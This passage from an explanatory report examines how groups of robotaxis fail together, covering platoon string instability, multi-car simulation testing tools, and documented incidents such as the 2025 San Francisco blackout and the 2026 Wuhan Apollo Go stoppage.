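Steering could cause a similar problem. Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026), in *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons*, study how small departures from the intended path pass from one car to the next. This matters more as cars rely less on detailed maps and more on their own sensors, because in a dense line the car in front blocks much of the view. They define the problem and propose two controllers, one that uses only onboard sensors and one in which each car receives information by radio from the car ahead.

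### What a test of one car can predict

A line of cars is easier to predict than most traffic because each car reacts to the one ahead but usually not to the one behind. Engineers can therefore have a single automated car follow a human-driven one, measure its gain at each frequency, and raise that gain to the power n to get the gain of a line of n identical followers.

Tests of two cars can predict how a longer line will behave if the disturbances are small, each car responds only to the one directly ahead, the line faces the same conditions as the test, and no car reaches a limit at which its behaviour changes. Gunter and colleagues' two-car tests correctly predicted that their full-size saloon would amplify a disturbance in a line.

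They did not predict by how much. In the simulation, the last car slowed from 50 mph to just under 34, while the real one slowed to 25. The average gain per car was about 1.15 in the simulation and 1.23 on the road. The simulated gain was only 6 percent too low, but after seven followers the real dip was about one and a half times the predicted one. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had fitted the equation to changes between steady speeds, and it was generally least accurate on sudden dips. The error in Milanés and Shladover's model of ACC also grew from car to car, with a typical speed error of 0.30 metres per second for the second car, 0.51 for the third and 0.82 for the fourth.

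So a two-car test is enough to reject a system whose gain is clearly above 1. Approving one whose gain is close to 1 is much harder. A gain of 1.05 turns a dip of 2 metres per second into 2.1, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. After 30 cars, the dip would be 8.6 metres per second.

Other failures appear only when testers drive a whole line of cars. With a single follower, a 6 mph dip from 50 mph would never have brought the car near 25 mph, the limit at which its ACC switched off. At ZalaZONE, the long gaps that damped disturbances on the circular track became a problem on the second track. The rear cars' sensors lost the cars ahead on a bend, so the rear cars accelerated towards their set speed of 100 km/h. Ciuffo and colleagues left these accelerations out of their analysis because the sensors' range and the shape of the road had caused them. But the accelerations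 are among the experiment's most useful results for finding fleet failures, since no gain measured on a straight road would have predicted them.

A car that tracks two vehicles ahead, or receives radio messages from several, also needs a test with more vehicles. Its response depends on how all those vehicles move together, so engineers have to vary more than the speed of one leader. A line of three cars might be enough to measure the response of a car that tracks two ahead, and the two in front could have human drivers.

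String instability is therefore a fleet failure that road testing among human drivers can reveal, if engineers look for it. Whenever a robotaxi follows a car that slows and recovers, its log records both cars' speeds, and a few thousand such events would give a fair estimate of the gain over a range of frequencies. Engineers would not find the instability by counting crashes, takeovers and completed trips. Logs of a robotaxi following human drivers can't be used in the same way to predict what happens when two robotaxis meet at a narrow gap or a four-way stop, because each car then reacts to the other.

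## What simulations with several self-driving cars have found

In a simulator, the same driving software can control every vehicle, so researchers can study how robotaxis respond to one another. Research groups have run thousands of such simulations, mostly of junctions and merges, and have found collisions and deadlocks that involve no human driver.

### Why a scripted vehicle is not a second car

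Engineers usually test one self-driving car among scripted traffic through scenario-based testing. They turn a general situation, such as joining a motorway, into a set of concrete tests by choosing values for the traffic's speed, the length of the slip road and the gap the other cars leave.

There are far too many combinations to run them all, so most research tools search for the ones that cause failures. They run a batch of scenarios, score how close each came to a failure, and build the next batch by altering and combining those that came closest.

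Suppose a robotaxi on a slip road draws level with a scripted vehicle on the motorway, both travelling at 20 metres per second. The robotaxi's planner predicts that the other vehicle will hold its speed, so the robotaxi slows to 18 and merges behind it. The robotaxi passes the test, but its prediction was correct only because the other vehicle was scripted to hold its speed. If a copy of the robotaxi's software drives the other vehicle instead, each car predicts that the other will hold its speed, and both slow to 18. They are still side by side, neither has the gap it was aiming for, and both may slow again.

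A better script helps only partly. Many simulators make scripted vehicles brake for the car in front, which stops them from ramming the car under test, but the scripted vehicles still don't predict what that car will do or adjust their plans accordingly.

Cavaleri and colleagues illustrate the difference with two vehicles whose starting points and destinations stay the same. The automated car avoids a collision when the other vehicle follows a script, but the two collide when the driving software controls both, so an engineer who ran only the scripted version would have recorded a pass.

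The example also suggests a way to recognise a true interaction failure. Engineers can rerun a collision between two automated cars, replacing each car in turn with a scripted one that keeps to its original plan. If the collision disappears both times, it depended on the two cars reacting to each other. If it still happens in either rerun, one car has a fault that an ordinary test could have found.

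### Testing a driving system against its own copies

Scripted traffic also causes false alarms. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested one car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, among vehicles that drove at a constant speed and did not react to other traffic. In 240 hours of testing, they recorded 1,109 scenarios with collisions and found the scripted vehicle solely responsible in all of them. In 1,097, it had driven into the back of the Apollo car, which was waiting at a stop line or cruising normally.

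Their own tool, DoppelTest, avoids the problem by running Apollo in every car. If two of them collide, at least one must have broken a traffic rule or made a poor decision. Because both run the same program, the researchers can report a bug in Apollo without working out which car was to blame.

A DoppelTest scenario contains two or more cars, each with a route and a start time, a timetable for the traffic lights, and sometimes pedestrians. A genetic algorithm makes new scenarios from old ones by swapping cars between them, changing start times or adding a road user. It favours scenarios in which road users come close together, routes cross, and cars make many different decisions or break rules. The simulations used a map of a real street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and another by stop signs.

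In 240 hours, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with violations. The researchers rejected 42 of these because a scripted pedestrian had walked into a slow-moving car that had right of way. Because only the cars ran copies of the same software, someone still had to assign blame by hand whenever a pedestrian was involved. The other 123 came from eight kinds of bug. The researchers submitted a fix for one of them, which Apollo's developers accepted.

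One of the collisions required three automated cars:

1. The first car has stopped in its lane. The second pulls into the oncoming lane to go round it, detects the third approaching, and stops on the centre line to let it pass.
2. The third car now has a stationary vehicle in its way. It tries to go round by crossing the centre line itself, finds the first car there, and stops too.
3. Since the third car has stopped, the second resumes its manoeuvre and pulls back into its original lane. By then the first car is moving at 10 metres per second, and the two collide.

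This looks like a true interaction failure. The second car stopped for the third, creating an obstacle that the third then tried to avoid. The third car's stop then caused the second to start moving again. An engineer could script a scene like this after seeing it, but would be unlikely to think of it beforehand.

Most of the 123 violations were simpler. In 33 cases, a car crept over the line at a stop sign without fully stopping. In five, a car stopped on the line at a traffic light and then drove on while the light was red, and in two, the software failed to find a route that existed. None of these 40 violations needs a second automated car to occur. The other 83 were collisions, and in 60 of them a car failed to react properly to something that moved slowly into its path or suddenly changed direction. A well-chosen scripted vehicle might have exposed those faults too.

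In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested one self-driving car at a time in finely tuned situations where it had to switch from waiting to going ahead. They found major defects in Apollo and three other open driving systems, including accidents and traffic violations. So when two copies of Apollo collide, the cause may be a weakness in Apollo that has little to do with the other car being a copy.

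DoppelTest would also miss a deadlock, such as four cars waiting for one another at a stop sign, because it checks only for collisions, red-light violations, missed stops and missing routes. The argument about blame doesn't apply to deadlocks either, because every copy may be obeying the traffic rules, and the fault then lies in how their decisions combine.

### Searching for deadlocks

A test for deadlocks has to distinguish cars that are stuck from cars waiting at a red light or in a queue. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a wait-for graph, which has a point for each automated car and an arrow from each car to any other it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, the cars are deadlocked.

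Driving software often gives no sign of what a car is waiting for, especially if the software is a neural network. STCLocker therefore infers the arrows from how the cars move. It draws an arrow from car A to car B if two conditions hold:

- A has been practically stationary for five seconds.
- The path that A seemed to intend before it stopped overlaps, in both space and time, with the path that B seems about to take.

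Suppose car A is going straight across a junction, and car B is about to turn left across its path. A stops to let B turn, and B stops to let A pass. Five seconds later, A's planned path still runs through the place that B is about to cross, so STCLocker draws an arrow from A to B. The same calculation for B gives an arrow back to A. The two arrows form a loop, so STCLocker reports a deadlock.

If A were instead queuing behind B at a red light, A's path would run through B, giving one arrow. But B's path would lead away from A, so there would be no arrow back. STCLocker would not report a deadlock, and both cars would move when the light changed.

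To find deadlocks, the tool looks for routes that cross and adjusts the start times so that the cars reach the crossing point together. If car A would get there after 12 seconds and car B after 18, it starts A three seconds later and B three seconds earlier. It also scores each crossing point by adding the difference in arrival times to the two cars' speeds there. A low score means that the cars arrive slowly and at nearly the same moment, so each is more likely to stop for the other.

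Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems in CARLA, a widely used simulator. One was Roach, a neural network trained by trial and error, and the other was OpenCDA, a modular research system whose cars can exchange messages. The scenarios took place at a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge, with up to about six automated cars. Each search lasted two hours. The table gives totals across the four locations, averaged over five runs.

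| Driving system | Search method | Deadlocks flagged by the program | Deadlocks confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

For the two systems together, STCLocker flagged 188.2 deadlock scenarios, against 58.8 for DoppelTest's search, the better of the two alternatives. After watching the recordings, the researchers confirmed 94.6 of STCLocker's scenarios, about half, and 34.2 of DoppelTest's. A simpler program that only timed how long cars stood still was less accurate, with people confirming 46 percent of its reports for Roach and 20 percent for OpenCDA.

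The manual check also leaves OpenCDA and Roach with almost the same confirmed totals, at 48.2 and 46.4, so there is little evidence that Roach coordinates better. OpenCDA, whose cars communicate, had nearly twice as many flagged deadlocks as Roach, which surprised Cheng and colleagues. They suggest that OpenCDA's fixed rules for cooperation are too sensitive to the order in which cars make decisions.

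The simulations also gave little evidence that exchanging messages helped. In one motorway case, an OpenCDA car slowed to join a convoy while the convoy's leader slowed to keep out of its way. A radio link between robotaxis could prevent this, but only if the software also has a rule for which car goes first.

### Many interactions with few cars

DoppelTest's search rewards rule violations, and Cavaleri and colleagues say this leads it to find the same problems repeatedly. Their tool, EVITA, rewards variety instead. It counts an interaction whenever a car changes its planned path and a nearby vehicle, traffic light or road sign probably caused the change.

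Some driving systems update their plans constantly, so EVITA has to ignore routine adjustments. FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner, for example, calculates a new path at every step of the simulation. EVITA adds up the distances between the positions in the old plan and those in the new one, and counts a change only if the total is above a threshold. It then sorts the changes by size and direction, such as a shift to the left or backwards. The search favours scenarios with many interactions, a pattern unlike those of earlier scenarios, and as few cars as possible.

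Engineers can find the cause of a failure more easily in small scenarios. These scenarios are also closer to what a growing fleet will encounter first, since automated cars will meet in pairs long before they often meet in larger groups.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared two search methods, EVITA and DoppelTest, by testing FrenetiX on five road layouts modelled on real suburban roads and American highways. They ran each search ten times. EVITA produced more interactions and more kinds of collision on every layout, and more collisions in total on four of the five. Most of EVITA's scenarios had two to four cars, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight.

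In tests of Apollo on the Sunnyvale street that Huai and colleagues had used, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. The researchers define a kind of collision by the part of the car that was hit and the relative speed and angle of the impact.

Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this explanation, but the Apollo results don't. In the Apollo tests, DoppelTest produced about as many interactions as EVITA, and they were slightly more varied, but it produced far fewer kinds of collision. Something other than variety must explain at least part of EVITA's advantage.

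Most collisions in both sets of tests happened at relative speeds of around 10 or 20 km/h, and many resulted from failed attempts to overtake. On a real street, such collisions might cause too little damage to be reported.

These results don't show how many of the collisions were true interaction failures, because Cavaleri and colleagues sort collisions by impact, not by whether a scripted vehicle could have caused the same crash. The swap test would show this, and running it on a few dozen collisions would take little work.

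*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) tests a single car with simple driving rules among scripted traffic, rather than several self-driving cars. The "agents" are testing programs, not cars. One generates difficult conditions, such as fog or darkness, another compares how the car drives with and without them, and a third selects where to search next.

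On a simulated highway, the three programs together found 52 failures per 100 scenarios, compared with 12 for the first program alone. At a roundabout, the first two programs found slightly more failures together than all three did. The method might help engineers search for failures in simulations with several automated cars, but these results are not evidence about fleets.

### Cars with different conventions

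DoppelTest, STCLocker and EVITA all run copies of one driving system together in simulation. In a city with several robotaxi companies, each company's cars will also meet cars whose software follows different conventions.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a simple case of this with language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI text model, to move right for emergency vehicles, in line with American driving protocols, and another to move left, which they describe as the Indian convention. The GPT-4 Vision model described each scene in words, and the two GPT-3.5 models chose what their cars should do.

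Before this specialised training, the models failed to coordinate in 2 of 40 simulations (5 percent). Afterwards, they failed in 31 of 40 (77.5 percent) and did not leave a clear path for the emergency vehicle. Each model had learned a rule that was sensible on its own but incompatible with the other model's rule.

These results are very little evidence about robotaxis. GPT-3.5 is many generations out of date, and it chose actions from written descriptions. With only 40 simulations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the higher failure rate runs from about 62 to 88 percent. That is clearly above the rate for the untrained models, but the researchers had built the conflict into the training, so the result mainly shows that the models followed the rules they had learned. Cars for the American and Indian markets would also rarely share a street. A more realistic conflict would involve two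 companies in one city that had made different choices about something the law doesn't cover, such as which car should reverse out of a narrow street.

Still, the experiment shows why tests with copies can't replace tests with mixed fleets. Running the same software helps when every car should do the same thing, such as pull over to the right. It can be a disadvantage when one car has to go and the other has to wait, as at a narrow gap between parked cars. A company could fix every deadlock between its own cars and still have trouble with a competitor's.

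Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same goal can often solve such problems by communicating. They expect failures to persist where agents have too little time to communicate, or where communicating takes too many resources. A fast-approaching ambulance may leave the cars only a few seconds to agree.

### Junctions built for automated cars

If every car were automated, engineers could remove traffic lights and stop signs and let the cars coordinate directly. In a system designed by the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, an approaching car requests a path across the junction from a computer there. The computer approves the request only if no other car will be in the same place at the same time. Cars can then cross from every side with few stops, often passing very close to each other.

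Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car breaking down in the middle of a junction where a computer grants self-driving cars reservations to cross. Without special safeguards, cars with valid reservations kept driving into the wreck, and the researchers judged the system unsuitable for use. When the computer stopped granting reservations after a crash and warned the other cars, the pile-ups were much smaller.

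Today's robotaxis don't cross junctions this way, so the study doesn't measure their current risk. It shows how the damage from an ordinary breakdown can depend on the share of cars that are automated. Among human drivers, a car that stalls in a junction usually has space around it, because people need wide gaps. Once automated cars use that space to move more traffic, the same breakdown can involve many more vehicles. A road test among human drivers could reveal how often cars break down, but not how large the resulting crash would be at a junction redesigned for automation.

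### Training among copies

Developers may be able to avoid many of these failures by training driving software among copies of itself. This method, called self-play, has produced very strong programs for games such as chess and Go.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained driving software on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with the same neural network controlling the surrounding traffic and no data from human drivers. In simulation, the software averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It also outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including one based on recordings of real traffic.

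This is the best evidence that copies of one system can avoid getting in each other's way. A car that often meets copies of itself in training can learn which of two cars should go first, because the reward falls whenever both wait or both go. Self-play also reduces the problem Manheim raised about learned models in unfamiliar conditions, because the software has trained on streets full of automated cars.

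At a rate of one incident per car every 17.5 years, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving around the clock would have one about every six days. The simulator gave the software direct information about its surroundings, so the 17.5-year figure doesn't include errors from real cameras and lasers.

Another risk is that copies learn a convention that works only among themselves. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with a shared goal can often reach it in many ways that are incompatible with each other. One company's cars might learn to let the car on the left go first, while a rival's learn to let the car on the right go first. The benchmark results make this less worrying, because the software also drove well around vehicles that weren't running copies of it. But they don't show how it would cope with another company's software trained separately through self-play.

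### From simulation to real fleets

The simulations show that interaction failures are possible in several quite different driving systems, but not how often a real fleet would have them. A search tool is designed to produce failures, so the number it finds depends on how well it searches and how long it runs. For example, STCLocker confirmed nearly three times as many deadlocks as DoppelTest, even though both tested the same driving systems.

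The random searches in the same study come closest to measuring how often deadlocks occur. A random scenario took about 57 seconds to create and run, so a two-hour search would cover about 125 scenarios at each location, or 500 in all. By that estimate, people confirmed deadlocks in about 1 percent of the random scenarios for Roach and 4 percent for OpenCDA.

Each scenario placed several automated cars around the same junction or merge, with randomly chosen routes. The failure rate therefore doesn't apply directly to ordinary traffic, where a robotaxi service could not operate if it failed that often. To estimate a rate for a city, researchers would need to know how often robotaxis meet in such groups, which the companies don't publish.

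When Cheng and colleagues switched off the part of STCLocker that adjusts start times, the number of flagged deadlocks fell from 65.4 to 37.4 for Roach and from 122.8 to 99.4 for OpenCDA. Many of Roach's deadlocks therefore seem to depend on cars arriving almost together. If such arrivals are rare on real streets, the search will make the problem look more common than it is. Robotaxis leaving a stadium in a steady stream would arrive together more often than those scattered across a city.

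The simplified sensing could make these simulations produce too many failures or too few. DoppelTest and STCLocker give each car the exact positions of the others, and EVITA's tests of Apollo build on DoppelTest's set-up. On a real street, two identical cars would receive slightly different measurements at slightly different times, which might be enough to make one go first. But a parked van might also hide one car from the other, or a sensor might misjudge a car's speed. Either might cause a failure that the simulation could not produce.

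The choice of software is probably the greater limitation. Roach, OpenCDA and FrenetiX are research systems. Apollo comes from the company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, but outsiders can't tell how much of the open-source version those cars use. A commercial operator has much more money for testing than a university group and may already have added rules to break ties. Even so, commercial robotaxis have had stand-offs on public streets, so the problem isn't confined to research software.

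For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at a long-established car company to assess 17 academic studies of testing, including STCLocker. The practitioners considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, but said STCLocker could become more relevant in large settings with many automated vehicles.

That ranking makes sense for crashes that can kill people, and for a company whose automated cars seldom meet. It is less persuasive for a robotaxi operator with hundreds of cars in one city, where a deadlock can hold up an ambulance. It also creates a problem when a fleet grows gradually, because if engineers wait until their cars meet often before testing how they interact, the first large test will take place on public streets.

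The practitioners also worried that many academic methods were too complex and produced unrealistic scenarios. Many of their own scenarios were based on recorded drives, which they could not yet freely search or alter. A recorded vehicle can't react to the tested car, so a company with a library of recordings would have to build new simulations before it could run even a two-car test.

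## How robotaxi fleets have failed on public streets

Since 2022, journalists, city officials and bystanders have documented at least eleven incidents in which several robotaxis failed together. Most took place in San Francisco, where Waymo has more cars than in any other city. The evidence for many of them is a phone video and a short statement from the company. Outsiders know much more about the failures during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, because a state regulator questioned Waymo and the city filed its own account.

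### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure linked to a substation fire hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were dark by noon. In a response to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

When a Waymo car at a dark traffic signal requests confirmation from a remote assistant, it waits at the junction until someone replies. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, with no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars were left waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

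The city's records show that firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for other crews. This was well before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably did not cause the blockage. From about 3 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers were also phoning Waymo's first-responder hotline, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). By 8 pm they had made 31 calls totaling more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold, so the hotline was short of capacity too. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

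Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm. Cars already stuck stayed where they were, and the others still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot through the same gridlock. Some of Waymo's facilities had lost power. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive from that evening. At 5:46 pm he wrote that a Waymo was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire. At 8:24 pm she replied that all the locations he had sent were clear.

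Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages in the area. The commission defines a stoppage as a car standing for at least two minutes and being unable to proceed without outside help. There were nearly two stoppages per car, so SFCTA, the county transportation authority, overstates the number of cars when it describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 63, people had to retrieve the car, though some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

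The count is a poor measure of how much trouble the backlog caused. It includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and gives a two-minute stop the same weight as an hour-long one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

San Francisco's count is smaller but closer to what people on the street experienced. The city used phone calls and staff reports to identify 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several robotaxis. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

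A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another completely blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was on its way to a burning building. Waymos also delayed public transport seven times, once for 41 minutes. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, believes that many more delays went unrecorded because its staff had more urgent work. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four.

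Waymo supplied the explanation for the backlog, and the city's long waits on the hotline are consistent with it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software fault in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. The cars waited for a reply, as their designers intended, but the design worked only if replies came quickly.

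### How a backlog forms

Suppose that 800 robotaxis each meet 10 dark traffic signals an hour and request confirmation at 5 percent of them. That makes 400 requests an hour. Ten assistants who each take two minutes per request can answer only 300 an hour, so the backlog grows by 100 requests an hour.

The backlog eventually stops growing, because waiting cars meet no more signals and so make no new requests. Once 200 cars are waiting, the 600 still moving make 300 requests an hour, as many as the staff can answer. By then a quarter of the fleet is stopped at junctions, and each car waits 40 minutes for a reply.

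A company testing 20 cars in the same blackout would get 10 requests an hour. One assistant could answer 30 an hour, so every car would get a quick reply.

The table separates the effect of fleet size from the effect of simultaneous demand. It assumes that each car meets one dark signal every 20 hours on an ordinary day.

| Robotaxis | Requests an hour, ordinary day | Requests an hour, blackout | Requests staff can answer an hour |
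|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 10 | 30 |
| 800 | 2 | 400 | 300 |

Here, the staff can easily handle a fleet of 800 cars on an ordinary day or a fleet of 20 in a blackout, but a blackout overloads the staff of the larger fleet. The larger fleet falls behind because it has 40 times as many cars but only ten times as many assistants. With 40 assistants, it could answer 1,200 requests an hour and would get through the blackout without a backlog.

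A company has good reason not to hire those 40 people. On most days cars request help at different times, so a few assistants can serve many cars, which is a large part of why a robotaxi is cheaper to run than a taxi. A few assistants are not enough in a blackout, when all the cars need help at the same time.

Waymo's published figures suggest that the load was less even than in the example. The 7,000 dark signals crossed that day average about eight per car across 829 cars. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000. At two minutes a request, 70 people could answer 2,100 requests an hour. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation and had taken place between noon and 6 pm, the average would have been under 1,200 requests an hour.

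So the average load doesn't explain the backlog. The requests may have come in a short burst, each reply may have taken much longer than two minutes, or much of the staff may have been busy with other cars. Gridlock probably added requests, since a car stuck at a blocked junction may also need help. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo product director at the March hearing blamed the scale of the evening's blackout combined with the system's caution at dark junctions. That account is consistent with any of these explanations.

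The confirmation checks dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The company has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals spike. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there request fewer confirmations. In the example, cutting the share of signals that cars ask about from 5 percent to 2 percent would reduce the load to 160 requests an hour, which ten assistants could easily handle.

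Earlier road testing could have revealed the problem. If a test with 20 cars in a small outage showed that each car makes half a request an hour, anyone could calculate that 800 cars would make 400 requests an hour. The smaller outages therefore provided the rate needed to predict the larger load. They were misleading only if Waymo judged them by whether the cars got through.

Problems with Waymo's hotline had already appeared in an earlier emergency. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called it five times in four hours and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. Its recall filings suggest that its national fleet was then less than half its December size.

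### More than 100 cars stop in Wuhan

Shortly before 9 pm on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the police about Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road. Police put the number at more than 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Other reports give figures from 80 to 200. Baidu had about 400 driverless cars in the city, according to Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, so the police figure would be about a quarter of the local fleet.

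Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a passenger named Lu who could not reach anyone through the emergency button or the phone on the rear screen. After nearly two hours his car drove itself to the side of the road, but he stayed inside, afraid to get out, until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 pm. Several other vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis, according to iFeng Tech's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Police said nobody was hurt.

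The police gave only a preliminary cause, "system failure", as translated in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Two more specific accounts have circulated since.

By one account, the cars lost their connection. Customer service staff told stranded passengers that there was a network problem, but a helpline's statements during an emergency are weak evidence about a technical cause. The iFeng Tech commentary also blames a break in communication with Baidu's cloud platform for making the cars stop on the spot, but it gives no source.

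The other account is that Baidu's engineers stopped the cars. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says a preliminary investigation found that engineers, acting without authorisation, had ordered moving cars to halt so that they could collect data. Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, a Vietnamese report, gives a similar account. Both reports are second-hand.

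NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. But by late July neither the government nor Baidu had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that they still had not done so in early September, a few weeks after Baidu quietly resumed limited service in the city's outer districts.

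On either account, this was a common-cause failure. A single fault or command stopped the cars, and each would have stopped even with no other robotaxi nearby. So many passengers then needed rescuing at once that they seem to have overloaded the helpline. Neither account explains why most of Baidu's local fleet was unaffected, although many of the cars may have been off the road at that hour.

The cause determines what kind of test could have revealed the problem. If the cars lost their connection, engineers could have found the weakness with one car on a closed road, by cutting its link and seeing whether it stopped in a live lane or pulled over first. Lu's car did eventually reach the side of the road without a driver, so at least one of the cars could still steer. If engineers sent the command, no amount of driving among human drivers would have exposed the danger, because the danger was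 in who was allowed to stop a hundred cars at once. Requiring engineers to try every such command on a few cars in a depot first would have limited the damage.

### Cruise's lost connections

Lost connections had stopped groups of robotaxis long before the Wuhan incident. Over about 90 minutes on 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped around San Francisco after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages that Wired reported that summer. On a Friday night in August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach district. Cruise blamed poor mobile reception, which it attributed to the crowd at a music festival elsewhere in the city.

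The June 2022 stoppage is a clear common-cause failure if the messages were accurate. The North Beach case is also better described as a common-cause failure, although it resembles an overload because a network ran short of capacity. The festival crowd's phones, not the robotaxis, would have created most of the demand, so a single Cruise car in the same street would presumably have lost its connection too.

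City officials documented dozens of cases of self-driving cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic in the months before the state commission approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

The Cruise cases offer some support for growing fleets in steps, because they showed with a small fleet that cars relying on a remote connection can stop together. But if a lost connection also stopped the cars in Wuhan, the Cruise cases did not prevent the same failure at another company in another country four years later. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, as Cyprus Mail recounts, and the company later closed.

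### Robotaxis in each other's way

In the dead-end stand-off of December 2025, Waymo cars got in each other's way. The video Zhou describes shows one facing uphill and touching another, which had apparently been pulling out of a driveway. A third was trying to come down the street but could not get past, and it blocked the man filming, who had just driven out of his garage.

Waymo confirmed that two empty cars had made minor contact at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street. Its roadside team drove them back to the depot. The video begins after the contact, and Waymo didn't say what each car was doing just before it. If one car was standing still when the other reversed into it, the moving car would have hit a badly parked van in the same way, and an ordinary test with one automated car could have found the fault. If both were manoeuvring and each misjudged what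 the other would do, it was an interaction failure. Waymo could probably tell which happened by replaying the scene from its logs with a scripted vehicle in place of each car.

A video from November 2024 shows a situation closer to the narrow gap between parked cars. Two Waymos are stuck behind an Amazon van on a San Francisco street. A third, apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, has stopped with a fourth behind it. The van created the gap, but the robotaxis had to settle which of them would go through and which would back away. The video doesn't show how long they took.

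The clearest interaction failure, which hurt nobody, occurred in the summer of 2024. Waymos in a San Francisco parking lot kept honking at one another, sometimes in the middle of the night, and woke the neighbours. Waymo said it had recently added a feature that makes a car honk when another vehicle reverses too close to it. The feature had worked well in city traffic, but the company had not expected it to go off so often in its own lots. It then changed the software.

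That case shows what tests among human drivers can miss. When a robotaxi honks at a car on the street, it warns a human driver, who usually brakes. In a lot full of robotaxis, cars reverse past each other all night, so the same rule can set off honking again and again. Engineers may learn little about four-way stops from watching a depot, but it is a good place to see how a rule written for human drivers works between two copies of the same software.

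All three cases needed only a few robotaxis, so a company could expect to see them while automated cars still make up a small share of traffic. No video or report shows four robotaxis deadlocked at a four-way stop. The exposure rule is one reason to expect such deadlocks to still be rare, and remote assistants may quickly resolve any that occur.

### Crowds, closed roads and floods

In other incidents, something outside the fleet stopped or misled several cars at once. After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in gridlock. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and had to be towed. One resident sat in traffic for two hours, and people left their cars to shout at the empty vehicles. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* places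 the jam near the Presidio and Crissy Field and lists no injuries. Waymo said congestion had disrupted its operations.

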